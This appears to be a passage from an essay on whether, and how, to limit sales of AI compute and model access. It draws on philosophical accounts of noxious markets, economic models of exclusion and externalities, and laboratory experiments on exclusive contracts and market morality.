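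Satz proposes four tests for a noxious market. Two concern its results, which are extreme harm to individuals and to society. The other two concern its participants: whether they have too little knowledge or control, and whether one side is desperate. Unlike Walzer's approach, these tests do not require people to agree on what the good being sold means, which is an advantage for something as new as model access. Suppose a developer sells 70% of its capacity for running a new frontier model to three companies for two years.

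Harm to individuals is extreme, in Satz's sense, if it leaves people without a minimum of well-being or control over their own lives. She mentions a famine in Bangladesh in which rice became too expensive for the poor, while rich households were safe because their tenants paid them in rice. A bulk sale that leaves small shops with slower customer service software falls far short of extreme harm. It would come much closer if the model offered the only good defence against a wave of cyberattacks and hospitals could not get it. The three companies would then be protected, as the rich households were in the famine.

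Satz argues that a market harms society when it undermines people's standing as equals. Selling a model to three companies for accounting and customer letters doesn't do this, but selling a political party sole use of a model far better than any other at persuading voters might. Satz also describes a slower process, in which influential people buy their way out of a shared problem. Officials who can protect their own children from bad schools, for example, may find it easier to cut school budgets. Similarly, if the biggest banks and ministries had early use of a model that finds flaws in software, they would have less reason to press for protection for everyone else. However, a head start of a few weeks might help protect everyone if the early users repaired software that everybody shares.

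Satz thinks imperfect information is most dangerous when a contract takes a long time to complete. A two-year contract may cover models that do not yet exist, and neither side can know what those models will be able to do, even if both are large companies with good lawyers. She also considers serious effects on people outside the deal. Most big contracts have some effect on outsiders, so this test will rarely settle the matter alone.

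The three companies are far from desperate, but Satz's test also covers urgently needed goods that only a few suppliers offer, and few developers can offer a frontier model. Small customers are therefore vulnerable, though they would depend on those few developers even if nobody bought in bulk. The bulk sale makes their position worse only by using up capacity they might have bought.

So most bulk sales of model access pass Satz's criteria. The ones that do badly involve exclusive access to something that bears on elections or the safety of essential services. Even then, Satz warns that the law shouldn't necessarily ban the sale, since a ban may have worse results or drive the trade underground. She gives the example of the *Titanic*, where access to a lifeboat depended on the ticket. Guaranteeing every passenger a lifeboat place would have removed the humiliating part of that arrangement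 while still allowing first-class cabins. A developer could similarly set aside some capacity for hospitals and sell the rest as it pleased. Satz gives no numerical thresholds and expects reasonable people to disagree about when a market becomes unacceptable.

### The case for free sale

The American legal scholar Richard Epstein would allow far fewer limits. In "Why Restrain Alienation?" (1985), he treated the right to sell as a normal part of ownership and accepted only two grounds for restricting it. The first is that a sale may help someone harm outsiders, as when a dealer sells a gun to a violent criminal. The second is that being able to sell may encourage people to exhaust a common pool, a resource that many people use and nobody owns. People who can sell their fish, for example, have a reason to keep fishing after their families have enough to eat.

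AI chips are not a common pool, since every chip has an owner. On Epstein's principles, that leaves harm to outsiders as the reason to limit sales. His followers can say that the harm usually comes from how compute is used, not from its sale. A law against hacking punishes the hacker, while a limit on renting compute also burdens many honest customers. Such limits lower the price that owners can expect, so investors build fewer data centres and the shortage gets worse. Owners may also keep their chips and perhaps use them less productively than the buyers would have. If the problem is that some people can't afford compute, giving them money leaves everyone free to trade.

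This is a powerful argument against limits that aim only to spread chips more evenly, but it is less persuasive where punishment would come too late. According to *Epstein on alienation*, a libertarian reply, Epstein himself accepts restrictions on guns, liquor, narcotics, votes and certain books, including one explaining how to build an atomic bomb. The reply objects that Marxist books have done far more harm and that Epstein wouldn't ban those. He could answer that a political book has to persuade its readers before it does harm, while a bomb manual gives them the means to kill. A model that writes working attack software is more like the manual, because it gives users the means to do harm.

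Epstein's exception for votes matters even more here because a vote is a small share of control over other people's taxes and laws, and a buyer who collected enough votes could take from citizens who never sold theirs. If a large enough holding of compute, or sole access to a very capable model, gave comparable control over a government, then limiting it would fit Epstein's concern with harm to outsiders, without any appeal to equality. The disagreement would then be over the factual question of whether such holdings could give anyone that control, which scenario studies of power seizure examine.

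In 1985, the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman gave wider grounds for inalienability rules. She thought they could be justified as a second-best remedy when markets fail, as a way to ensure a benefit reaches a particular group, or as a protection for democratic government, which some free markets would disrupt. All three justifications could apply to compute. For instance, a ban on reselling public computing grants would keep the grants with researchers and discourage applicants who only wanted the money.

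Margaret Jane Radin's "Market-Inalienability" (1987) argues that some things, such as babies, may be given away but not sold, because treating them as merchandise damages our idea of what a person is. This has little bearing on chips, since nobody's identity depends on them. Her earlier commentary on Epstein, "Time, Possession, and Alienation," is more relevant. It points out that theories of property give time quite different roles. Anyone who examines each transfer only at the moment it happens will miss an accumulation that takes ten years.

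### When a risk is enough

Most of the feared harms have not happened. Some of them could not be undone, so requiring proof of harm before limiting sales would be too strict. But almost any sale carries some risk, and a rule against all risk would stop trade. Even Nozick let people prohibit activities that were too dangerous to others, provided they compensated those whom the prohibition disadvantaged.

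A rough calculation brings out what the two sides need to show. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *r* the amount by which a limit lowers its yearly probability, and *C* the yearly cost of the limit, including delayed research and lost sales. The authority that applies the limit may abuse its power too, so let *q* be the yearly probability that it does equal harm. The limit is then worthwhile if

(*r* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

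If a limit costs $4 billion a year and lowers the yearly risk of a $2 trillion harm from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm a year and is well worth having. If it also creates a 0.4% yearly risk of equally serious abuse by the authority, the net reduction is only 0.1 percentage points, or $2 billion. That is less than the limit costs, so people would be better off without it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence, but they show how a small error in estimating the risk of abuse by the authority can reverse the conclusion.

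How easily the decision can be reversed also matters. A developer can withdraw API access later, so a faint suspicion is a weak reason to block it. A modest probability of grave harm could be enough to block exports of chips or weights, which are harder to reverse.

Pettit's followers can partly avoid these calculations, since in their view being at someone's mercy is already a loss of freedom, even if that person never does anything. They still have to say how much power is too much. Every landlord and employer has some power over others, and a rule against all such power would need an enormous state to enforce it.

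### Who restrains the authority?

The most awkward objection to restriction is that it could concentrate the power it was meant to disperse. An official who can approve or refuse every large sale of compute decides which companies grow, and could reward friends, punish critics or keep the best models for the government. Taylor quotes the republican political theorist Frank Lovett, who warns that a state strong enough to regulate away every private advantage might itself become a great source of domination. A large developer would also have every reason to lobby for a licence that its smaller competitors can't get. Taylor writes in the Niskanen Center's *Commercial Republicanism* that the state should refuse to manage the economy for the benefit of privileged insiders.

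Pettit's answer is to make public power hard to manipulate. He argues that laws should be general, known in advance and binding on those who make them, that several bodies should share power, and that a majority should not be able to change basic laws too easily. For compute, the condition on laws favours a numerical cap over case-by-case approval. If no buyer may hold more than 40% of the compute, officials have to count chips but cannot choose which buyer wins, and sellers still decide whom to supply below the limit. Exemptions give officials discretion again, so a cap with many exemptions may be little better than case-by-case approval.

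But general rules have weaknesses too. A buyer can get around a cap by splitting its purchases among subsidiaries, and a cap on the number of chips goes out of date as chips improve. A cap also does little against misuse, since preventing misuse probably requires some judgement about particular buyers. Taylor concedes that administration often requires a good deal of discretion.

Published criteria can narrow that discretion. An authority might have to state which risks it considers, give written reasons for each refusal and decide within 60 days. If it missed the deadline, the sale would be approved automatically. Applicants could then compare their treatment with that of others, which would make favouritism easier to prove. But an authority concerned with weapons or hacking will want to keep some of its reasons secret, and automatic approval could let through a sale that should have been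 stopped.

Courts can check whether an official kept to the criteria, but they are slow compared with the market. A developer that wins its case after two years may find that the chips it wanted are obsolete and its competitor has taken the customers. Judges also tend to defer to governments on national security. Review would therefore work better if a court could suspend a refusal quickly, at least where the government cannot point to a specific danger.

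Dividing the decision among several bodies makes it harder for any one of them to abuse it, but the effect depends on whether they must agree to approve a sale or to refuse one. If each of three agencies can veto a sale, a company that wants to block a rival needs to win over only one of them. If all three must agree to refuse, winning over one achieves little, but a dangerous sale goes ahead whenever one agency is careless or friendly with the buyer. The better arrangement depends on whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal would be harder to correct. Requiring agreement to refuse makes sense for ordinary API access, while the case for requiring agreement to approve is stronger for exports of weights or very large numbers of chips.

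## Economic models of sales that harm outsiders

Economists usually judge a sale by adding up everyone's gains and losses, including those of people who had no part in it. By that standard, most resale of compute does good. Suppose a developer has leased chips for a year at $2 an hour and finishes its project early, and a drug company would pay up to $4 an hour for them. If the lease allows resale, the two can settle on $3 without an official having to find out who needs the chips more. The developer more than recovers its rent, the drug company pays less than the chips are worth to it, and chips that would have sat idle are used.

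### The case for an open market

Salmon (2025) argued in the Bloomberg essay *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that compute should trade on a public exchange, as oil does. At the time, an AI company that wanted chips had to call a cloud provider and ask for a price, which made it hard to shop around. Salmon described a plan from Auctionomics, the company of the Nobel Prize-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom, and OneChronos, which builds exchanges. The plan was to use combinatorial auctions, in which bidders name several packages they would accept and what they would pay for each. One bidder might prefer Nvidia's newer B200 chips but take more hours on H100s at a slightly lower price, while another might need an unbroken week. The aim is to find the combination of bids with the highest total value.

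Resale also makes buying compute less risky, because a developer that reserves too much can sell the surplus. Futures contracts, which set a price today for chips delivered later, would help data centre builders raise money. Easy resale discourages hoarding, because a company that leaves chips idle gives up the rent it could have earned on them. Salmon admitted that a transparent market might raise sellers' margins if demand grew faster than supply.

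The general argument behind such proposals is the first welfare theorem. Trade leads to an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing if no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, people can trade everything that matters to them, and sales affect outsiders only through prices. The compute market meets these conditions poorly because a few companies dominate it and some uses of compute hurt people who never bought any. The theorem also measures value by willingness to pay, so a rich company's minor project can count for more than a poor hospital's urgent one.

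### When a higher price is a harm

Suppose the leading developer's demand raises the rent on chips from $2 to $3 an hour. A university that rents 1,000 hours a month pays $1,000 more, and the chips' owner receives $1,000 more, so the total benefit is unchanged. If the university gives up 200 hours that it valued at $2.50 each, they go to someone who values them at $3 or more, and the total benefit rises. This is why economists normally see no case for intervening against a pecuniary externality.

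This reasoning fails if a buyer is large enough to move the price on purpose. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) summarises earlier work on firms that buy more of a scarce input than they need because their rivals depend on it more. A developer with its own data centres could spend $5 million renting other people's chips and leave them idle. If the higher chip price forced its rivals to raise their own prices, and the developer gained $8 million from the customers they lost, the rental would be profitable. The chip owners would gain some of what the rivals lost, but nobody would benefit from the work the idle chips could have done.

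The other exception is a missing market. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when people cannot insure against every risk, or when lenders know too little about borrowers, price changes can make the whole economy less efficient. For example, a start-up might have $4 million in cash and a project worth $10 million to society. The compute it needs would have cost $3 million, but the price doubles to $6 million and no bank will lend it the missing $2 million. The chips go to a user who values them at $6 million, so society loses $4 million. A cap on large buyers might help the start-up, but a loan or a futures contract that fixed the old price would also help, without keeping chips from anyone willing to pay for them.

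### Paying a seller not to sell

Some harms do not come through prices. Say company A would pay up to $10 million for a block of compute, but is so careless about security that the sale would cost outsiders $15 million. The sale would make society $5 million poorer. The English economist Arthur Pigou would have taxed A by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could often solve such problems by bargaining.

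If a single company would bear the whole $15 million loss, Coase's answer works well. That company can offer the seller $12 million to keep the chips, which is more than A will pay and less than the company would lose. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses sales of this kind and takes its title from a real case. Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union, and other countries feared that it might sell weapons or nuclear material. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid, $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

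In one model, a seller has a single item. Each possible buyer places a value on the item and would suffer a loss if another buyer got it, with the size of the loss depending on which buyer that was. The seller announces the rules of the sale in advance and can commit to them. If selling to any buyer would harm the others more than it would benefit that buyer, the seller earns most by keeping the item and charging each possible buyer an amount equal to the largest loss it could suffer from a sale to another.

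Suppose two developers each value a block of compute at $10 million, and each would lose $15 million if the other got it. The seller tells them that if one refuses to pay, the other will get the block. Both pay $15 million, so the seller collects $30 million and keeps the block. Leaving it unsold is efficient, because selling it to either developer would lower the combined value to all three parties by $5 million. But the developers are $30 million poorer than if the seller had never owned the block, and other owners now have a reason to build things that people will pay to keep off the market.

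The result is efficient only if the seller knows how much harm each buyer would do. Jehiel and colleagues give an example with two buyers (figures multiplied by 100 here). Each buyer's value for the item and the harm it would do to the other buyer are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only that buyer knows them. The seller's best policy is to refuse any buyer whose value is below 75. A buyer with a value of 80 can get the item even if it would do 100 of harm, while a buyer with a value of 70 is refused even if it would do only 10. The harm a buyer would do doesn't affect what it will pay, so the seller can take only the average harm into account. The seller still earns about 111 on average, more than the item could be worth to either buyer, because even a buyer with no chance of getting it pays 37.5 for protection against its rival.

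The seller must also be able to keep its promise. Ukraine destroyed its missiles, but a chip owner who is paid not to sell still has the chips the next month and can again threaten to sell them.

If the $15 million loss is instead divided among 1.5 million people, each loses $10. Together they would still gain by outbidding A, but each would rather let the others pay. Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, shows that private agreements can work even when many people are involved. In his example, many beekeepers' bees pollinate many growers' apple trees. If the beekeepers can control where their bees fly, they can serve only the growers who pay, and a private contract leads to roughly the right number of bees. If the bees fly everywhere, a grower who stays out of the contract gets nearly the same pollination without paying. Protection from A's carelessness is like the second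 case, because nobody can limit it to those who paid.

The seller could try to make every payment decisive by promising to keep the chips only if all 1.5 million people pay. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) explains why this fails in large groups. If one letter in a thousand is lost, about 1,500 payments will be missing even if everyone is willing to pay. The seller therefore has to accept some missing payments, and then no single payment matters, so the sale to A goes ahead.

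Maskin's remedy is for the government to make everyone who benefits from the private contract pay the fee it sets, whether or not they signed it. Officials then don't have to estimate the harm, but the victims have to pay to stop the sale. A tax of $15 million on A would also stop the sale without charging the victims, but someone would have to calculate the amount.

### Buying to keep a rival out

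In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might acquire a patent it will never use. *Potential Competition and Antitrust Analysis* (Salop, 2021) applies the same reasoning to any input that a new competitor needs.

Suppose one company is the only seller of frontier model access in a country and earns $100 million. A data centre that would let a newcomer compete comes up for sale. If the newcomer buys it, competition lowers prices and each company earns $35 million, so the newcomer will bid up to $35 million. The incumbent would lose $65 million in profit, so it will bid up to that amount. It wins by paying slightly more than $35 million and leaves the building empty. The whole $65 million is foreclosure value, because the incumbent has no other use for the data centre. It can outbid the newcomer because a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn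 together.

Customers lose more than the companies gain. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and serving another customer costs nothing, the value customers get beyond what they pay is about $50 million under the monopoly and about $120 million under competition. Adding the companies' profits brings the totals to $150 million and $190 million. Customers lose $70 million through higher prices, but only $30 million of that goes to a company. The customers could in principle pay to stop the purchase, but they face the same difficulty as the 1.5 million outsiders.

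Monopolists do not always win such auctions. Salop notes that a newcomer may have much lower costs or a better or very different product. A newcomer that would earn $70 million after entering could outbid the incumbent's $65 million. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when research success is uncertain, the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time. This finding is reassuring about research races but applies less well to a finished data centre, where the buyer knows what it will get.

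Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the result assumes nobody can transfer the patent afterwards. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, but it may then sell the patent to the incumbent instead of competing. In the example, a newcomer that owned the data centre could earn $35 million by using it or up to $65 million by selling it to the incumbent. Free resale gives an asset to whoever will pay most, which here is the incumbent that wants to leave it empty.

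### Capacity that arrives in stages

Manufacturers keep making chips, so an incumbent that buys one data centre will soon find another for sale. *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) showed that the usual argument for lasting monopoly can fail when many units of capacity are sold one after another, because keeping a rival out today affects the cost of keeping it out later.

Suppose two data centres are auctioned in quick succession, and the newcomer needs only one of them to compete. If the newcomer loses the first auction, the incumbent will buy the second data centre for $35 million and keep $65 million of its monopoly profit. If the incumbent loses the first auction, it will earn $35 million. Winning the first auction is therefore worth only $30 million to the incumbent. The newcomer will pay up to $35 million, because it knows that if it loses the first auction it will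 lose the second too, so it wins the first and the monopoly ends.

Timing can reverse this result. If the second data centre comes up for sale only halfway through the period in which the companies earn their profits, the incumbent earns $50 million of monopoly profit before it has to bid again, and can then buy the second one for $17.5 million. The first data centre is therefore worth $47.5 million to the incumbent, more than the newcomer will pay. Krishna found that the outcome also depends on how much capacity arrives early and how heavily companies discount future profits.

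A long reservation can remove the protection that separate sales give the newcomer. If the owner sells both data centres in one contract, the incumbent will again bid up to $65 million and the newcomer only $35 million. The owner gets at least $35 million, compared with about $30 million from separate auctions, so it has a reason to offer the single contract. This strengthens the case for treating reservations of future output more strictly than purchases of existing chips.

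Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, found that even when two bidders start out identical, one ends up with all the capacity if, in the final stage, each extra unit adds more to a company's payoff than the one before. Economies of scale alone are not enough for this to happen.

### Contracts that all the buyers sign

A dominant seller can also keep a competitor out by signing customers to exclusive contracts. In Rasmusen and colleagues' main example, a market has 100 customers, and a new supplier needs 15 of them to cover its costs. Once 86 have agreed to buy only from the incumbent, just 14 remain, so the new supplier doesn't enter. A new chip designer could face this problem if the large cloud companies had all signed exclusive contracts with its competitor.

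Economists of the Chicago School had argued that such contracts could not be profitable. A monopoly price might cost each customer 14 and earn the seller only 10, so the seller could not afford to compensate the customers for signing. Rasmusen and colleagues replied that a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because the competitor will stay away either way. All the customers might then sign without compensation, although they would be better off if they all refused.

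The incumbent can also pay some customers and exploit the rest, as Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston stressed when they refined the analysis in 2000. Suppose the new supplier needs 41 customers, so the incumbent has to sign up only 60. Paying each of them 14 costs the incumbent 840, and its monopoly earns 1,000 from all 100. The remaining 40 customers receive nothing and pay the monopoly price, although they signed no contract. Landeo and Spier (2009), in another paper called *Naked Exclusion*, tested offers of this kind on people.

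These models do not show that exclusive contracts are usually harmful. In *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accept that exclusion works only under limited conditions and that the cost of the contracts normally makes it unprofitable. In *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive*, Gratz and Reisinger (2011) describe a market in which exclusive contracts lower consumer prices.

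Segal brought many such cases into one general model, in which a single party trades with several others and each trade affects the rest. Suppose a cloud company has three blocks of chips to sell to three developers. Each block is worth 6 to the developer that buys it, but the other two developers each lose 4 because they fall behind. Each sale therefore lowers the combined total for all four companies by 2. A developer that expects the other two to buy will lose 8 whether or not it buys, so it will still pay up to 6 for a block of its own. All three agree to buy at that price. The cloud company earns 18, but each developer is 8 worse off than if nobody had bought, so the combined total falls by 6.

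The cloud company profits because each sale makes it worse to be left out. Segal shows that when the seller makes its offers publicly, it sells too much if trade harms those who do not trade, and too little if trade helps them. Secret offers create a different problem because the seller can't promise one buyer that it will limit its sales to the others. His measure of efficiency covers only the seller and its possible buyers, so it leaves out any additional danger the developers' race poses to the public.

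### Four rules applied to one sale

The data centre example can also show the effects of different rules if we add a second case, in which the incumbent would use the data centre to improve its service. Its profit would rise to $140 million and its customers' gain to $70 million, for a total of $210 million, more than the $190 million under competition. It would then bid up to $105 million. The comparison assumes that the two cases are equally likely and that only the incumbent knows which is true. The table shows the total for companies and customers in millions of dollars.

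| Rule | Incumbent leaves it empty | Incumbent uses it well | Average | What the authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150 | 210 | 180 | Nothing |
| Cap that stops the incumbent buying | 190 | 190 | 190 | Who controls how much compute, including rented compute |
| Approval, with no mistakes | 190 | 210 | 200 | Profits, customers' gains and the buyer's real plans |
| Equal prices | 150 | 210 | 180 | Every buyer's terms, and which buyers are comparable |
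| Tax of 50 on the incumbent's purchase | 190 | 210 | 200 | Who controls how much compute, and roughly how much harm the purchase does |

The cap is worth having on average, although it blocks the good purchase along with the bad one. It may also discourage the building of data centres. With the incumbent out of the auction, the newcomer might bargain the price down to $15 million. If the data centre cost $20 million to build, nobody would build another, even though competition would raise the total by $40 million. Innovation could suffer too, because newcomers hope to become incumbents. Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries*, show that rules protecting newcomers raise profits early in a company's life and lower them later, so the rules can either increase or reduce research overall.

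Approval gives the best result if the authority never makes a mistake, but every incumbent will say that it plans to use the data centre well. A wrong approval costs $40 million and a wrong refusal $20 million. If the authority is equally likely to make either mistake, approval beats the cap only when the authority is wrong less than a third of the time. If the procedure also costs $5 million in delay, that threshold falls to a sixth. The incumbent would gain up to $30 million from being allowed to buy the data centre and leave it empty, so it could spend nearly that much on lobbying.

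An equal-price rule changes nothing here, because there is only one data centre and the newcomer can't afford the price the incumbent will pay. To help the newcomer, the rule would have to include a duty to supply, and somebody would have to set a fair price. The rule works better against divide-and-conquer contracts. If the seller in the earlier example had to offer all 100 customers the same payment of 14, exclusion would cost 1,400 and earn only 1,000. Customers might still sign for nothing if each expected the others to sign. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) finds that the effect of such a rule depends on whether buyers become more or less eager to trade as others trade more. Equal prices can also shut out small users. A university might pay $5 million for capacity that nobody else wants at night, but it will get nothing if the seller has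 to charge everyone $30 million.

A tax of $50 million lowers the incumbent's highest bid to $15 million if it plans to leave the data centre empty, so the newcomer wins. If the incumbent plans to use the data centre, its highest bid falls to $55 million and it still wins. No official has to judge the incumbent's plans. Any tax between $30 million and $70 million would have the same effect, so the authority can misjudge the amount considerably and still get the right result. But the tax has to fall only on companies that already hold a lot of compute. If the newcomer paid it too, both bids would fall by the same amount, and the incumbent would win even if it planned to leave the data centre empty.

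A tax is less suitable when the damage rises sharply beyond a certain point. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limiting the quantity is then safer than setting a price if officials are unsure of the costs. If the incumbent expected control of the data centre to give it a hold over the government, it might value the purchase at far more than $105 million and pay the tax. A cap would still stop the purchase if the authority could find out who was really buying.

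## Laboratory experiments and opinion surveys

Economic models of exclusive contracts predict that customers will sometimes sign deals that leave all of them worse off. Most of these models also assume that nobody in a deal cares about the people outside it. Economists have tested both the prediction and the assumption in experiments where volunteers play simplified versions of these deals for small amounts of real money.

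### Contracts that shut out a rival

Landeo and Spier turned the model of Rasmusen and colleagues into a game for three people, an incumbent seller and two customers. The seller offers each customer a payment for promising to buy from nobody else, and each customer accepts or refuses. A cheaper supplier enters the market only if both refuse, so one acceptance keeps it out. Landeo and Spier varied whether the seller had to offer both customers the same amount, whether the customers could exchange messages before deciding, and whether a person or a computer made the offers (Landeo 2015, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*).

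When the customers could not communicate, they often failed to refuse the seller's offers together, even if the seller had to treat them equally and both would have earned more by refusing. Non-binding written messages helped them coordinate. When customers could send messages and the seller had to make equal offers, the seller had to offer more and the new supplier entered the market more often. A seller who could make unequal offers countered the messages by paying one customer well and the other very little. An equal-terms rule therefore helped most when the buyers could also talk to each other. That is awkward for compute, because the largest buyers compete with one another and might use such talks to fix prices.

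Customers also signed more readily when the offer came from a person than from a computer, although the computer only repeated offers that human sellers had made in earlier sessions. Landeo suggests that people may feel they owe something to a sales representative who has treated them fairly, and nothing to a rival they never meet. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) therefore added a fourth player as the rival, who earned money only if both customers refused. The customers still favoured human sellers, but both refused more often if the rival could send them messages. This is weak evidence of concern for outsiders, since the customers would also have gained from the rival's entry. A university that loses its place in a queue for chips can offer no such benefit to the companies ahead of it.

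In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) examined what happens when the seller approaches its customers one after the other. The subjects, 198 students in Copenhagen, played 20 rounds and earned about €19 each. If the rival entered, each of the two customers received 500 points and the seller 50. If it stayed out, each customer received 165 and the seller 500, before any payments for signing. Exclusion therefore lowered the three players' combined earnings from 1,050 points to 830.

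| How the seller made its offers | Rival kept out | Seller's average profit | Customers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once, equal | 53% | 143 | 791 |
| Both at once, unequal allowed | 59% | 166 | 755 |
| In turn, second customer sees the first offer | 81% | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 74% | 194 | 693 |

Unequal offers alone made no significant difference, but approaching the customers in turn did. The first customer knows that if he refuses, the seller can still afford to pay the second enough to guarantee his signature, so in theory the first should sign for nothing. But first customers nearly always refused offers of 35 points or less, and sellers offered them about 185 on average. Once the first customer had signed, the seller no longer needed the second and offered him less than 6 points on average.

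Boone and colleagues see no honest reason for a seller to stagger its exclusive contracts, so they conclude that competition authorities should be on high alert when one does. That conclusion is too strong for compute, because customers need capacity at different times and their old contracts expire on different dates. Staggering would be more suspicious if several customers wanted capacity at once and the seller still dealt with them one by one.

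In a similar experiment, the economist Angela Smith found that exclusion becomes more likely when the seller needs fewer signatures. This suggests that limiting the share of customers a seller may bind by contract could help, even if each contract remains legal.

The sellers in these games have no innocent reason for wanting exclusivity, such as raising money for a new data centre. The games therefore show that exclusion can work, but not how often real exclusive contracts are meant to exclude rivals. The stakes were also tiny, with a customer in Copenhagen losing less than one euro a round when the rival stayed out. Companies with months to negotiate and billions at stake might avoid the students' mistakes, but their suppliers might also be better at dividing the buyers.

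### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Landeo also reviews two experiments on suppliers that compete with their own customers, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. In the first, from 2001, Stephen Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Christopher Snyder had a single supplier sell to two competing firms. An independent supplier that made private offers had trouble restricting sales, because neither firm could be sure how much the supplier would sell to the other. When the supplier owned one of the firms, total sales fell close to the level a monopolist would choose. The same happened when an independent supplier made its offers in public, so public offers hurt the final customers in this setting.

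In the second, Normann (2011) had two suppliers compete. Prices were higher when one of them also owned a firm in the market below, but that supplier did not stop selling to outsiders altogether. An AI developer that rents compute from a competitor is therefore at greater risk if it has only one possible supplier.

### Incumbents bidding against a newcomer

A single incumbent will often outbid a newcomer for a scarce asset, because it has a monopoly to protect. When there are several incumbents, each would rather let the others pay to keep the newcomer out.

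Suppose the government auctions four licences and a newcomer will pay up to $35 million for one. Two incumbents can shut it out by buying two licences each, but the price of every licence must then rise above $35 million, so each incumbent pays more than $70 million. If one incumbent asks for only one licence instead, the bidders want four in total and the auction ends at a price near zero. The newcomer wins a licence, and both incumbents pay far less.

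In *Demand reduction and preemptive bidding in multi-unit license auctions*, Goeree, Offerman and Sloof (2012) found that people often behave this way. They compared an ascending auction, like the one in the example, with a discriminatory auction, in which each winner pays its own bid. In the ascending auction, incumbents frequently asked for fewer licences to keep the price down, even when a newcomer would cost them a lot. It also raised less money and was worse at getting licences to the bidders who valued them most. Newcomers did about equally well in both auctions.

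The result suggests that several large AI developers are less likely to all pay to keep capacity from a smaller one. It also points to a different problem with having few buyers. They may divide the capacity among themselves at a low price without agreeing to.

### Does trading make people care less about outsiders?

In the best-known experiment on harm to third parties, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) offered people in Germany a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. Falk and Szech kept the mice participants saved. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people decided alone and another 72 took part in a market with one buyer and one seller. Each pair bargained over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died.

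Forty-six percent of those who decided alone took the money. In the market, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. When many buyers and sellers traded together, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. For goods with no moral significance, there was little difference between markets and individual choices. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, which would be a serious argument against leaving sales of compute to buyers and sellers. But Breyer and Weimann (2013) soon argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results supported the opposite conclusion.

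Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a flaw in the earlier experiment, which was that people who decided alone chose once, while the traders bargained ten times. To separate the effect of trading from that of repetition, they ran both versions with one round and with ten. In Zurich, 404 people chose between taking up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and having the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Nearly everyone saw this as a moral choice. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

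The table shows the share of people who were willing at least once to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds was the same, bargaining made no significant difference.

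Part of the increase over ten rounds comes from how willingness was counted, since a person who gave in once and refused nine times still counts as willing. Using each person's median answer instead gives a ten-round figure of about 57% in both versions. That is still well above 41%, so repetition itself seems to matter. Some people may have felt that a generous choice in one round excused a selfish one in another.

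This weakens the case for treating a sale as morally worse than other ways of using the same chips. It also somewhat supports Nozick's reply that an owner could have harmed outsiders just as much by keeping its holdings. But about four in ten people gave up a stranger's operation for 10 francs or less in a single decision, with or without a market, so third parties can't rely on sellers' consciences to protect them.

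They still provide some evidence, though. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, 2015) describes an experimental market in which firms could make a product cheaply in a way that harmed a third person, or pay more to make it with less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers paid extra for the less harmful product, even when more sellers competed. In China, the harmful product was more common, although people cared about others just as much when no market was involved. In both countries, buyers showed less concern for the third person than people who made a similar choice outside a market. So markets may still weaken moral concern in some settings, as Bartling and colleagues accept.

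The harm in all these experiments was certain, and the students knew who or what would suffer it. A sale of compute usually carries a small risk of harm spread over many strangers, and the person who signs the contract is acting for shareholders. Both differences could make a company care less about outsiders than the students did. But a company also has a reputation to lose, which could make it care more than the students, who were anonymous.

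### What people consider a fair price

Surveys can show which limits people would regard as fair. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1986) described short cases to residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. In one case, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% considered the increase unfair. But when a shortage made a grocer pay 30 cents more for each lettuce and the grocer raised its price by the same amount, 79% of 101 respondents found the increase acceptable.

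Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler inferred that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and sellers to their usual profit, so a seller may pass on a higher cost but shouldn't profit from a shortage. Of 101 people, 74% objected to a store auctioning its last popular doll before Christmas, although most accepted the auction if the money went to charity. By this standard, people would probably accept a cloud company raising its prices because electricity had become more expensive, but not because a large developer was desperate for chips.

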